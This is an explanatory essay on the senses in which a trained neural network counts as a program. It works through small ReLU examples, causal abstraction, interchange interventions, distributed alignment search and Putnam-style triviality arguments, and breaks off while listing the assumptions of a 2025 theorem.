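# In what sense is a trained neural network a program?

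## Neural networks, algorithms and the meanings of "program"

An artificial neural network is a computation that turns one list of numbers into another by repeated multiplication and addition. The input might represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the output a label or a guess at the next word. Engineers choose the order of the operations, but an automatic procedure called training sets the numbers to multiply by, using examples of the behaviour the engineers want. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks with billions of these numbers, and nobody wrote the procedure they use to translate a sentence or add two numbers.

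People disagree about whether a network contains such a procedure at all. Many researchers who study the inside of networks hope to recover one and write it down, much as a programmer can work out what unlabelled machine code does. A more skeptical view is that a network is a very flexible curve that training has bent to fit the data, and that its individual numbers mean nothing in particular. The disagreement is partly about how networks work and partly about the word "program", which people use for at least five different claims.

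### The parts of a network

The simplest kind is the feedforward network, which *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (2026) describes as a directed graph without cycles. Each connection has a number called its weight, and each node has one called its bias. Training sets both, and from here on "weights" refers to both. A node multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and its bias, and usually passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. A node that uses this function is called a ReLU unit, or neuron, and a row of nodes that work side by side is called a layer. The numbers that the nodes produce while the network processes an input are its activations, which change with the input while the weights stay the same.

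The non-linear step makes networks hard to understand. Without it, any stack of layers would collapse into a single matrix, which is easy to understand completely. Velez-Ginorio, Amin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compiling to linear neurons* that a matrix's effect on a handful of basis vectors determines its effect on every input. Nothing comparable exists for a non-linear network.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

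$$d(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-y) + \mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$$

The network has two inputs, x and y, two ReLU units, and an output that adds the units' values. The weights are 1 and −1 into the first unit and −1 and 1 into the second, and all biases are zero. If x and y are bits, the output is 1 when they differ and 0 when they are the same.

Most language models use an architecture called the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, or list of numbers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each layer "reads" from the stream through one matrix and "writes" its result back through another.

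MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers alternate with attention layers. An MLP layer processes each token separately, using ReLU units or close relatives of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) states that each of these neurons adds one fixed vector to the stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It has several attention heads, each of which computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from every token. The better an earlier token's key matches the current token's query, the more of the earlier token's value goes into the current token's stream.

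Training starts from random weights. The computer runs the network on an example and calculates a single number, the loss, that measures how bad the output was. It then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt* (February 2026), wrote out the whole process in 200 lines of Python. The file trains a transformer with 4,192 weights on about 32,000 first names. Over 1,000 steps the loss falls from about 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols, to about 2.37. The network then generates names such as "karia" and "vialan", although the file contains no rules about names.

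Researchers looking for structure in a trained network usually look for features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture. The network often represents a feature as a direction in its activations, which is a particular weighted mixture of neurons. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. For example, the units that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, together with the weights that combine them, can form a circuit that detects cars.

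"Feature" is the harder of the two words to define. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), considers several definitions and is not fully satisfied with any. If features are properties that people can put into words, the definition excludes any feature for which humans have no concept. If every function of the input is a feature, an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" counts as much as "car" does. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which one can decompose a network's activations, but concedes that this definition is fuzzy.

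The architecture does not mark these units. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would change the numbers in the stream but not the network's behavior. Neurons are more natural candidates because ReLU acts on each one separately. Many researchers gave up on single neurons because of superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, but opinion has recently moved back a little. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that a network's own neurons and circuits are its readable parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

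### Functions, algorithms and programs

A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. On bits, the function that d computes pairs (0,0) with 0, (0,1) with 1, (1,0) with 1, and (1,1) with 0. An algorithm is a procedure of discrete steps, with named intermediate variables, that leads from the input to the output. A program is an algorithm written in a specific language. The neuroscientist David Marr made similar distinctions for the study of brains. He separated what a system computes and why (the computational level), the representations and steps it uses (the algorithmic level), and the physical machinery that carries them out (the implementational level).

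The gap between function and algorithm already shows up in networks with two hidden units. Compare d with

$$c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)$$

When x and y are bits, c also outputs 1 exactly when they differ. But its first unit counts how many of the bits are on, its second unit is active only if both are, and the output subtracts twice the second from the first. c therefore uses a count instead of the difference that d uses. Someone who saw only the four input-output pairs could not tell which network had produced them.

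The difference between a function and the steps that compute it also matters for larger networks. Karpathy remarks that the name generator learns no explicit rules, only a probability distribution that happens to reflect them. But a distribution over next letters is a function, and quite different internal steps could produce the same one. Some might use an intermediate variable for "the last two letters were consonants" and others might not, so we can't tell from the distribution alone whether the network uses rules.

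Saying which algorithm a program implements is also harder than it looks. In *Mathematical Informatics*, the computer scientist Thomas Seiller (2026) defines programs and algorithms as finite graphs whose edges carry operations. A program's operations are the primitive instructions of a particular machine, while an algorithm's are operations on abstract data, such as "take the remainder of x divided by y". A program implements an algorithm if one can build the program by replacing each edge of the algorithm's graph with a subprogram that performs that edge's operation.

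Seiller's main example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One version repeatedly takes remainders, and another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. Subtraction is one way to get a remainder (21 − 6 − 6 − 6 leaves 3, the remainder of 21 divided by 6), so every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version. The reverse isn't true, because a program could find the remainder by long division. So a single program implements many algorithms, some more detailed than others. Since even code that a person wrote doesn't implement a unique algorithm, it would be unfair to demand that a network does.

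### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who asserts that a trained network is a program may mean any of these:

1. **Running code.** A computer executes the network, as it executes any other software.
2. **Weights as instructions.** The architecture is a fixed interpreter, and the weights are the data that it interprets.
3. **Equivalent program.** Some program computes the same function as the network.
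4. **Implemented algorithm.** The network's own intermediate steps match those of one particular algorithm and fail to match those of rival algorithms for the same function.
5. **Short description.** The network has a description much shorter than the list of its weights.

Claims 1 to 3 hold for practically every network, including networks that nobody has trained.

Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, compared neural networks with ordinary programs by asking what people do with each. The two hardly differ in execution, since both are long sequences of instructions that take inputs, calculate and return outputs. They differ when people try to construct, understand or verify them. What a network has learned is also not in the code that runs it. Karpathy's 200 lines of code stay the same whether the network is trained on first names, city names or short poems. They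 are also the same at step 1 of training, when the network is guessing at random, and at step 1,000.

The weights do differ, which leads to the claim that they are the real program. The best-known version of this claim is Karpathy's 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In ordinary software, a person writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer executes. In "Software 2.0", the dataset and a rough skeleton, the architecture, replace the source code, training replaces the compiler, and the finished network is the binary. Olah drew a similar analogy, in which the weights correspond to a program binary, the architecture to the virtual machine that runs it, the activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. A network can also be compared to an FPGA, a chip made as a generic grid of logic components that becomes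 a specific circuit when an engineer loads a configuration into it. The architecture corresponds to the grid and the weights to the configuration.

These comparisons have been fruitful. Elhage and colleagues drew on them in aiming to reverse-engineer transformers, as a programmer might turn binaries into readable source code. But the comparisons establish very little about whether a network contains an algorithm. Random weights also make the architecture compute something, just as a random configuration turns an FPGA into some circuit. A telephone directory is data that a search routine interprets, but few people would call the directory an algorithm.

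What counts as the program also depends on where one draws the line between interpreter and data. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering*, summarises a later talk in which Karpathy added "Software 3.0", where the source code is the prompt a user types into a language model. In this scheme, the weights, which Karpathy treated as the program in 2017, are part of the computer.

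Training differs from compiling in a more serious way. A compiler starts from source code that already sets out a procedure, so anyone working backwards from the binary knows there was one to find. A list of names doesn't set out a procedure for producing names. Olah makes this point in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, saying that training goes directly from an objective to a set of parameters, without anything like source code in between. Recovering a program from a network therefore has to mean finding a procedure that the weights carry out, since there is no original to restore. One can accept all of Olah's dictionary without knowing whether a readable procedure exists.

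The equivalent-program claim is even weaker. The code that runs the network computes the network's function, so at least one such program always exists. If the set of inputs is finite, a table listing the output for each input is another. For Karpathy's small network, which handles up to 16 symbols from a vocabulary of 27, the table would need about 8 × 10²² entries for the full-length inputs alone, so nobody could write it out. The table still exists mathematically, but we can't learn from its existence what happens between the network's input and output.

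The remaining senses of "program" are the implemented algorithm and the short description. Each may or may not apply to a given network, so these are the senses worth arguing about.

### How short, and made of what?

Seiller considers the objection that a network's sequence of matrices is already an algorithm, since it specifies every operation. Seiller's reply is that an algorithm should give people an intelligible, communicable description of a process, and that a complete list of the matrices is too explicit to do so. To capture the difference, Seiller introduces succinct algorithms. Choose a function f that grows more slowly than n, so that f(n)/n shrinks towards zero as n grows. A program P admits an f-succinct algorithm if P implements some algorithm A with

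$$\mathrm{size}(A) \le f(\mathrm{size}(P))$$

Seiller then states that the proportion of programs of size n that admit such an algorithm tends to zero as n increases. The reason is that there are far fewer short strings than long ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 bits, but fewer than 2⁵¹ strings of 50 bits or fewer. A fixed procedure that expands each short string into at most one long one can therefore produce fewer than two in every 10¹⁵ of the long strings. The proportion is even smaller for longer programs.

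The counting argument has two limits. First, it needs the fixed procedure for expanding A back into P, which Seiller mentions when discussing the definition but does not include in it. Without that procedure, a graph with a single edge labelled "compute the answer" would be a tiny algorithm that every program implements. Second, even when the procedure is included and the result is sound, it concerns programs in general, and Seiller applies it only to "generic parameter configurations". Trained weights are not a random draw from all possible weights, and whether training tends to find the rare compressible ones is an empirical question on which the theorem has no bearing.

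The definition also works better for a growing family of programs than for a single network. Each network has one size, and a condition on how f behaves as n goes to infinity doesn't limit the value of f at that size, so for an actual network "much shorter" has to be a matter of degree.

An enlarged version of d shows the degrees. Suppose a network takes 1,000 pairs of bits and outputs, for each pair, whether the two bits differ. It needs 2,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units and 1,000 outputs. If every node connects to every node in the next layer, the network has 6 million weights, leaving out the biases, which are all zero. All but 6,000 of the weights are also zero. At 16 bits per weight, the full list takes 96 million bits.

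*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a general method for shrinking such a network into a program that simulates it, by deleting the neurons whose incoming weights are all zero and storing only the position and value of each remaining non-zero weight. Each position takes about 13 bits here, so the program needs roughly 80,000 bits for the positions, plus a little for the values. That is about a thousandth of the original size, but still far more than the few hundred bits needed for the sentence "for each pair, output the absolute difference".

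The 80,000-bit version is a much shorter description of the network, but it is no easier to understand than the weights were. So a short description is not enough for interpretability researchers, who also care what kind of parts it has.

In January 2026, as part of a case that training finds programs, Furman defined a program as a composition of simple pieces, each of which reads only a few inputs. The standard models of computation fit this definition. A logic gate takes two or three bits, and each step of a Turing machine, the idealised computer of theory, depends on one cell of its tape. Without the limit on inputs, any function would qualify, because a single piece could read the entire input and be a complete table of answers. The pieces must be distinct, but the values that pass between them may be continuous, so the definition does not exclude neural networks from the start.

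Furman's definition is attractive but too broad by itself. With enough two-input gates, one can build any finite table, and the result would be a program in Furman's sense but hopeless to read. The definition therefore also needs a limit on the number of pieces, which is roughly what Seiller's condition on size provides. Applying the definition to real networks is also difficult, because a neuron in a typical network takes input from every neuron in the previous layer, and there may be thousands of them. Unless most of those connections hardly matter, neurons are not the right kind of piece, and researchers have to find the pieces elsewhere in the network, for instance among its features.

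A network can implement a particular algorithm without having a short description. For example, it could compare its input with a million unrelated stored rows and output the entry beside the matching one. The algorithm would be table lookup, but a description of the network would be long because it would have to include the rows.

### One network, two algorithms

To implement an algorithm, a network needs activations that serve as the algorithm's variables. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues ask when neural networks implement discrete algorithms. They designed a small programming language called Cajal whose programs compile into linear neurons, so the compiled networks implement discrete algorithms by construction. Their compiler represents "true" as the vector (1,0) and "false" as (0,1). The program that swaps true and false becomes a matrix that swaps the vector's two entries.

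The compiler can't use just any representation. Suppose it used a single number instead of a vector, 2 for true and 5 for false. A program that always returns "true" would have to become a single weight w with 2w = 2 and 5w = 2, which no w satisfies. Cajal's designers know which vector stands for which value because they decided it. With a trained network, someone has to propose a translation between activations and variables and then test it. The leading test, causal abstraction, requires that changing the activations have the same effects as changing the corresponding variables in the algorithm.

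Two different translations of the network d can both succeed. On one reading, it is a lookup table with two rows. The first unit is active only when the input is (1,0), the second only when it is (0,1), and the output adds up the matches, giving 0 if there are none. On the other reading, it calculates the absolute difference between x and y. The first unit holds the amount by which x exceeds y, the second holds the amount by which y exceeds x, and the output is their sum.

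| Input (x, y) | ReLU(x−y) | ReLU(y−x) | Network's output | Table of two rows | Absolute difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (7, 4) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

When the inputs are bits, the two readings give the same value for each unit as well as the same output. "The input matches (1,0)" and "the amount by which x exceeds y" have the same value on all four inputs, and so do the two readings of the second unit. Recording the activations therefore does not help to choose between the readings. Neither does replacing one unit's activation with the value it takes on another pair of bits, because both algorithms finish by adding the same two numbers.

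The table and the calculation make different predictions only for inputs outside the original set. For (7,4) the network gives 3, as the calculation predicts, while the table has no matching row and predicts 0. (The counting network c, which agrees with d on every pair of bits, gives −9.) Calculating a difference is therefore the better description of d as a function on all numbers. But if the network only ever receives bits, the table describes everything that happens in it without error, and someone who prefers the calculation is relying on inputs that never occur.

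A claim that a network implements an algorithm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a set of inputs. This set is easy to specify for d, where it could be the four pairs of bits or all pairs of numbers. A language model has no such obvious set, and two researchers who examine the same weights may disagree about the algorithm because they have different inputs in mind.

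## What it takes for a network to implement an algorithm

Long before anyone tried to reverse-engineer a neural network, philosophers asked what makes it true that a physical object, such as a brain or a desktop computer, carries out one computation and not another. The simplest answer requires only a mapping. The object implements an algorithm if we can label each physical state it passes through with a state of the algorithm, so that the labels come in the order the algorithm prescribes.

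Such a mapping is too easy to find, because people can choose the labels after watching the object. Suppose a rock passes through seven slightly different states in seven minutes. If we label the odd states A and the even states B, the rock has run an algorithm that alternates between A and B. Hilary Putnam and John Searle relied on mappings of this kind when they argued that ordinary objects implement practically any computation.

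The philosopher David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the labels must also hold in situations that never occur. If the algorithm goes from state C to state D, it must be true that the object would go from a C-state to a D-state, however it got into the C-state and even if it never actually enters one. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012, written in 1993) sums this up as a requirement that the system's causal structure mirror the formal structure of the computation.

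Chalmers also required each of the algorithm's variables to correspond to a separate region of the object. A state of the algorithm is a set of values for all its variables, so an algorithm with 1,000 variables that take ten values each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states. Each state sets a condition on what the object would do next, and hardly any object meets all of these conditions by accident. An object can still implement several computations at once, as a computer does when it runs a text editor and a clock, but whether it implements a given one is a matter of fact.

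Requiring each variable to have its own region may be too strict. A computer with virtual memory, for example, stores a variable's value wherever there is free space. But Chalmers showed that dropping the requirement would be worse. If one could read each variable off the whole object by an arbitrary rule, the variables would no longer be separate parts that interact, and the extra structure would not constrain what counts as an implementation. Chalmers left open how far the requirement could be loosened. This matters for trained networks because they often spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other variables.

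### Interventions on both sides

Causal abstraction expresses the idea of mirroring as an equation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) offer it as a general account of implementation, for brains as well as artificial networks. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism, or rule, for calculating its value from those of other variables. In a network, every input and unit is a variable, and a unit's mechanism is its weighted sum followed by its non-linear step.

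An intervention on a causal model overrides a mechanism in it. In the simplest case, the experimenter holds a variable at a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run as usual. Neuroscientists can do this only crudely in a brain, but as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and set every activation in an artificial network exactly.

The network implements the algorithm if

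$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention i that the match covers. The symbols mean the following:

- L is the network (the low-level model) and H is the algorithm (the high-level model).
- i is an intervention on the network, and L_i is the network with that intervention in place.
- Run(L_i) is the list of values that all the variables of L_i end up with.
- τ is the alignment map, which translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables.
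- ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

If we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, we must get the same result as if we had translated the intervention first and then run the algorithm. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also give matching outputs for matching inputs.

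In the simplest alignment maps, the researcher sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover group to ignore. If the equation holds for such a map, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. This is close to Chalmers's requirement for separate regions, with groups of neurons as the regions.

### Two pairs of objects

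Psychologists have long used a task called hierarchical equality to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both, and "no" otherwise. The obvious algorithm has four input variables, two intermediate variables, B₁ and B₂, and an output, C. B₁ records whether the objects in the first pair are the same, B₂ does so for the second pair, and C is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree.

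Geiger, Harding and Icard give a ReLU network that implements this algorithm when the four inputs are bits. Its first hidden layer has four units:

$$H_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad H_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$
$$H_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad H_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)$$

These are two copies of the hidden layer of the small network d from the previous section. Write u for H₁ + H₂ and v for H₃ + H₄, so that u is 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it doesn't, and v does the same for the second pair. The second hidden layer calculates ReLU(u − v), ReLU(v − u), u and v. The output unit adds these with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99 and applies ReLU again, which gives

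$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(|u-v|-0.99(u+v))$$

An output of 0 means "yes", and anything above 0 means "no".

| First pair | Second pair | u | v | Output y | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

In the last row the sum is −1.98, which ReLU turns into 0. (An online copy of the paper prints the last two weights as +0.99. With that sign, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the answer would be wrong.)

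The four correct answers establish only that the network computes the right function. To show that it implements the algorithm, we also need an alignment map. The map pairs B₁ with the group {H₁, H₂}, and B₁ has the value "same" if the two activations are equal. It pairs B₂ with {H₃, H₄} by the same rule, and C with the output. The second hidden layer goes into the leftover group.

Suppose we run the network on (0,0,0,0) but set H₃ and H₄ to 1 and 0, the values they take on the input (0,0,1,0). Then u = 0 and v = 1, the output is 0.01, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". In the algorithm, the corresponding intervention sets B₂ to "different" while B₁ stays "same", so C also becomes "no". We could therefore have used the algorithm to predict the network's answer in a state that the input (0,0,0,0) never produces by itself.

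Replacing activations with those from a different input, as here, is called an interchange intervention. Setting activations to arbitrary numbers can create combinations that no input produces. For example, no input makes H₁ and H₂ active together. If both were set to 1, the alignment map would translate them as "same" because they are equal, but the later layers would react as they do to a difference. The map therefore has to leave such combinations undefined. Interchange interventions on H₁ and H₂ together never create them, because both values come from the same input.

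The test can also reject an algorithm that gets every answer right. On bits, the correct answer is "yes" exactly when an even number of the inputs are 1, so the order of the inputs doesn't matter. A second algorithm could therefore compare x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then check whether the two results agree. But the network's hidden units are all 0 both on (0,0,0,0), where x₁ and x₃ are the same, and on (1,1,0,0), where they differ. Whether x₁ equals x₃ therefore can't be recovered from the hidden units, so the network implements the first algorithm and not the second, however its units are grouped. The implemented-algorithm sense of "program" depends on being able to distinguish algorithms that give the same answers.

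### Variables at an angle

A person chose the weights of that network so that each variable would have neurons of its own. Training has no such aim. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that computes "x₁ and x₂" from two bits. Its hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2,\qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

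and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. The hidden layer is just the pair of inputs, rotated by 20 degrees.

Suppose a researcher guesses that h₁ stands for x₁ and h₂ for x₂. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (0,1) but replaces h₁ with its value on (1,1), which is 0.60. If the guess were right, this would make x₁ true and leave x₂ true, so the network would output "true". Instead the sum is −0.26 and the output is "false". But if the researcher first rotates the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, replaces the first coordinate with its value on (1,1), and then undoes the rotation, the sum is 0.08 and the output is "true". The network represents both variables, but each is spread across both neurons.

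A translation is a reversible change of coordinates, such as a rotation, so it loses no information about the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementation by first translating the network's variables into new ones, then looking for a constructive abstraction among the new variables.

In a layer with hundreds of neurons nobody can guess the right rotation, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues devised distributed alignment search to learn it:

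1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a layer of the network, and a number k of dimensions for the variable.
2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the variable set to its value on the source, and record the output. This is the prediction.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the chosen layer's activations in each case, copy k of the rotated coordinates from the source run into the base run, rotate back, and let the network finish.
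4. Compare the network's output with the prediction and adjust the rotation slightly to bring them closer. The network's weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.

The score, called interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the predictions are evenly split between two answers, swaps that do nothing useful score about 0.5. The procedure does not choose k, the number of dimensions, so researchers had to try several values by hand until *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns k along with the rotation.

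Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a three-layer network trained on hierarchical equality. The objects were random vectors, and the network's answers were all correct, even for vectors not used in training. With 16 neurons in a layer and eight dimensions for each of the two equality variables, the search reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. Without a rotation, the best score from a brute-force search over groups of neurons was 0.60, and the neuron-aligned map closest to the learned rotation scored 0.73. Scores for an alternative algorithm, in which the intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, stayed near 0.5.

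The algorithm appeared only after rotation, which is strong evidence that single neurons were the wrong parts to look at in this network. Some grouping of neurons might still have worked, because the brute-force search tried only blocks of adjacent neurons and missed at least one better candidate, the map that scored 0.73. The scores are also the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to learn the rotation.

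A region of a network's activations can have a perfect IIA for a variable without storing that variable. In a second experiment, the researchers used BERT, a language model from 2018, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". They found a region with an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word entails the second". But they could split that region almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The region held the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same check on the equality network gave an IIA of about 0.5, so that network had computed "same" or "different" and discarded the objects.

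The search can also create a match where there was none. In untrained networks that solved the task no better than chance, the search did not raise the IIA when the hidden layer was small. When the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, the IIA rose because some of the many random directions available moved the output in the desired way. A high IIA is therefore weaker evidence of a match when the layer is very wide, and it is worth comparing the result with that of an untrained network of the same size.

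### Checking every step

Another weakness of IIA is that it compares only the final outputs of the network and the algorithm, while the equation for causal abstraction requires them to agree on all the variables that the alignment map covers. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) makes this criticism and proposes a stricter test. It borrows the test from abstract interpretation, a method for analysing ordinary programs by tracking a rough property of each variable, such as whether it is positive, instead of its exact value.

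Their test needs translations in both directions. An abstraction function turns activations into the algorithm's values, as an alignment map does, and a concretization function turns the algorithm's values back into activations. The researcher cuts the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps and checks four axioms, each of which must hold on all but a small share ε of inputs:

| Axiom | What must agree |
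| --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | The network's state after each step, once translated, and the algorithm's state when run from the start |
| Component equivalence | The same, but with the algorithm performing only the latest step, from the network's own translated state |
| Prefix replaceability | The network's normal output, and its output when the algorithm replaces all steps so far |
| Component replaceability | The same, but with the algorithm replacing one step only |

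The prefix axioms are needed because small errors can add up. Each step of a proposed algorithm may be nearly right by itself, even if the steps run in sequence produce results far from what the network computes.

Palumbo and colleagues tried the axioms on a small transformer they had trained to solve 2-SAT. In this problem, the input is a formula such as "(a or b) and (b or not c)", and the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes it true. Their formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer got 99.76% of test cases right. Its first block collects the two halves of each clause in one place. In the second block, 34 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer test the formula against different assignments of true and false, of which only 32 are possible, and the output is "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active. The network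 therefore solves 2-SAT by brute force, which works only because the formulas are so small.

The first block passed easily. The clauses that the researchers read from its activations matched the formula on every test input, ignoring order within a clause, and replacing the block with a parser changed about 4% of the outputs. The 34 neurons were harder to describe, since many respond to several assignments and some become less active when a particular assignment satisfies the formula. The researchers described them in two ways, first with a simple list of the assignments that activate each neuron, and then with decision trees, which can also express the exceptions.

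| Description of the 34 neurons | Inputs with a wrong intermediate state | Outputs changed by the replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple list | 31% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18% | 1.3% |

Someone who checked only the outputs would prefer the simple list, although it is wrong about the neurons on nearly a third of inputs. The low rates in the last column also depended on the researchers' choice to turn "active" back into the number 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as active. Without this amplification, the replacement changed about 13% of outputs for the simple list and 25% for the trees.

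Palumbo and colleagues consider the axioms complementary to causal abstraction, while Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that abstract interpretation is a special case of constructive abstraction. Either theory permits comparing intermediate values as well as outputs, and someone explaining a network should compare both.

### How close, and under which translation?

Almost no trained network matches a readable algorithm exactly, so researchers need a standard for approximate matches. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define one that leaves three choices to the researcher: a measure of the distance between two results, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic, such as the average, that combines the distances into one number.

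Whether a network counts as implementing an algorithm can depend on these choices. The hand-built equality network above is always right if its inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 199. If they can go up to 200, it fails on inputs such as (200,0,1,0), where both pairs differ but one difference is 200 times the other. Only about one input in a million is like this, so the algorithm describes the network almost perfectly on average but is wrong in the worst case. The result can also depend on how finely values are compared. When Palumbo and colleagues examined a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, one intermediate step matched the proposed algorithm perfectly if they treated values with the same later effects as equal, but failed completely if they rounded values to one decimal place instead.

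Accuracy can't be the only standard. Whenever a network departs from an algorithm on a few inputs, someone can write a second algorithm that includes those departures as special cases, and it will fit better. Geiger, Harding and Icard observe that on a strict reading the network implements the second algorithm. But then the network never makes a mistake, because everything it does is part of the algorithm. To say that the network compares pairs and sometimes gets a comparison wrong, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit, and causal abstraction doesn't specify how much error to accept in exchange for simplicity.

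The choice of translations is even more open. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, report that there is still no consensus on which of several related notions of abstraction suits which situation. Most work on networks permits only linear translations, such as rotations, on the hypothesis that networks encode features as directions. Geiger, Harding and Icard leave the permitted class unspecified, and they show what a permissive choice would allow with a circuit for the equality task that has two intermediate values, D₁ and D₂. D₁ records whether the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. Nothing in the circuit records whether the second pair matches, but one can reconstruct that variable because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree. The reconstruction is reversible, so it qualifies as a translation.

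By this standard, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair in turn. But to imitate a change to the first comparison, an experimenter has to alter D₁ and also rewrite the rule for D₂, even though D₂ takes no input from D₁. Many people would say the circuit does not use the algorithm at all. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that it does, though they grant that such an implementation may explain little. Their position has a serious drawback. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that if every reversible translation is permitted, any algorithm fits any network that meets a few mild conditions.

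## Whether every network implements every algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem about neural networks in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* is a stronger version of an older argument that Putnam and Searle made about ordinary objects, such as rocks and walls. If the argument works for networks, then a network implements every algorithm for the function it computes. The implemented-algorithm sense of "program" would then be no different from the equivalent-program sense, which applies to practically every network.

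### Rocks and walls

Putnam's argument, published in 1988, has three premises:

1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because gravity, light and other outside influences keep altering it.
2. Any set of physical states can count as one state of an algorithm, however little its members have in common.
3. An object implements an algorithm if its physical states, grouped in this way, follow one another in the order the algorithm prescribes.

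The first premise implies that the object is in a new state at every step. The second implies that we can sort those states into groups that match any sequence we like, and the third implies that this sorting is enough for the object to implement an algorithm. So every object implements every algorithm that runs without input. Putnam extended the argument to algorithms with inputs and outputs. An object has to produce the right outputs to implement one of these, but he argued that any object that does so implements every algorithm with the same input-output behaviour.

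Searle argued in 1992 that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as the word processor WordStar. If having that structure is enough to run a program, the wall is running WordStar. Searle concluded that an object computes only relative to someone who interprets it, and that computation is not a physical property.

Chalmers replied that the labels must also hold in situations that never occur, rejecting Putnam's third premise and Searle's assumption that a pattern in the actual movements is enough. But he found this requirement too weak by itself. An object with a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings still implements every algorithm that takes no inputs. If the object also keeps a record of all its inputs, it implements every algorithm that matches its outputs. Chalmers therefore also required each variable to have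 its own region. The 2025 theorem gets around this second requirement, because many networks keep a record of their inputs and an unrestricted alignment map lets the researcher decide what counts as a region.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interchange interventions, including several at once, and it has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and of digital images.
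2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
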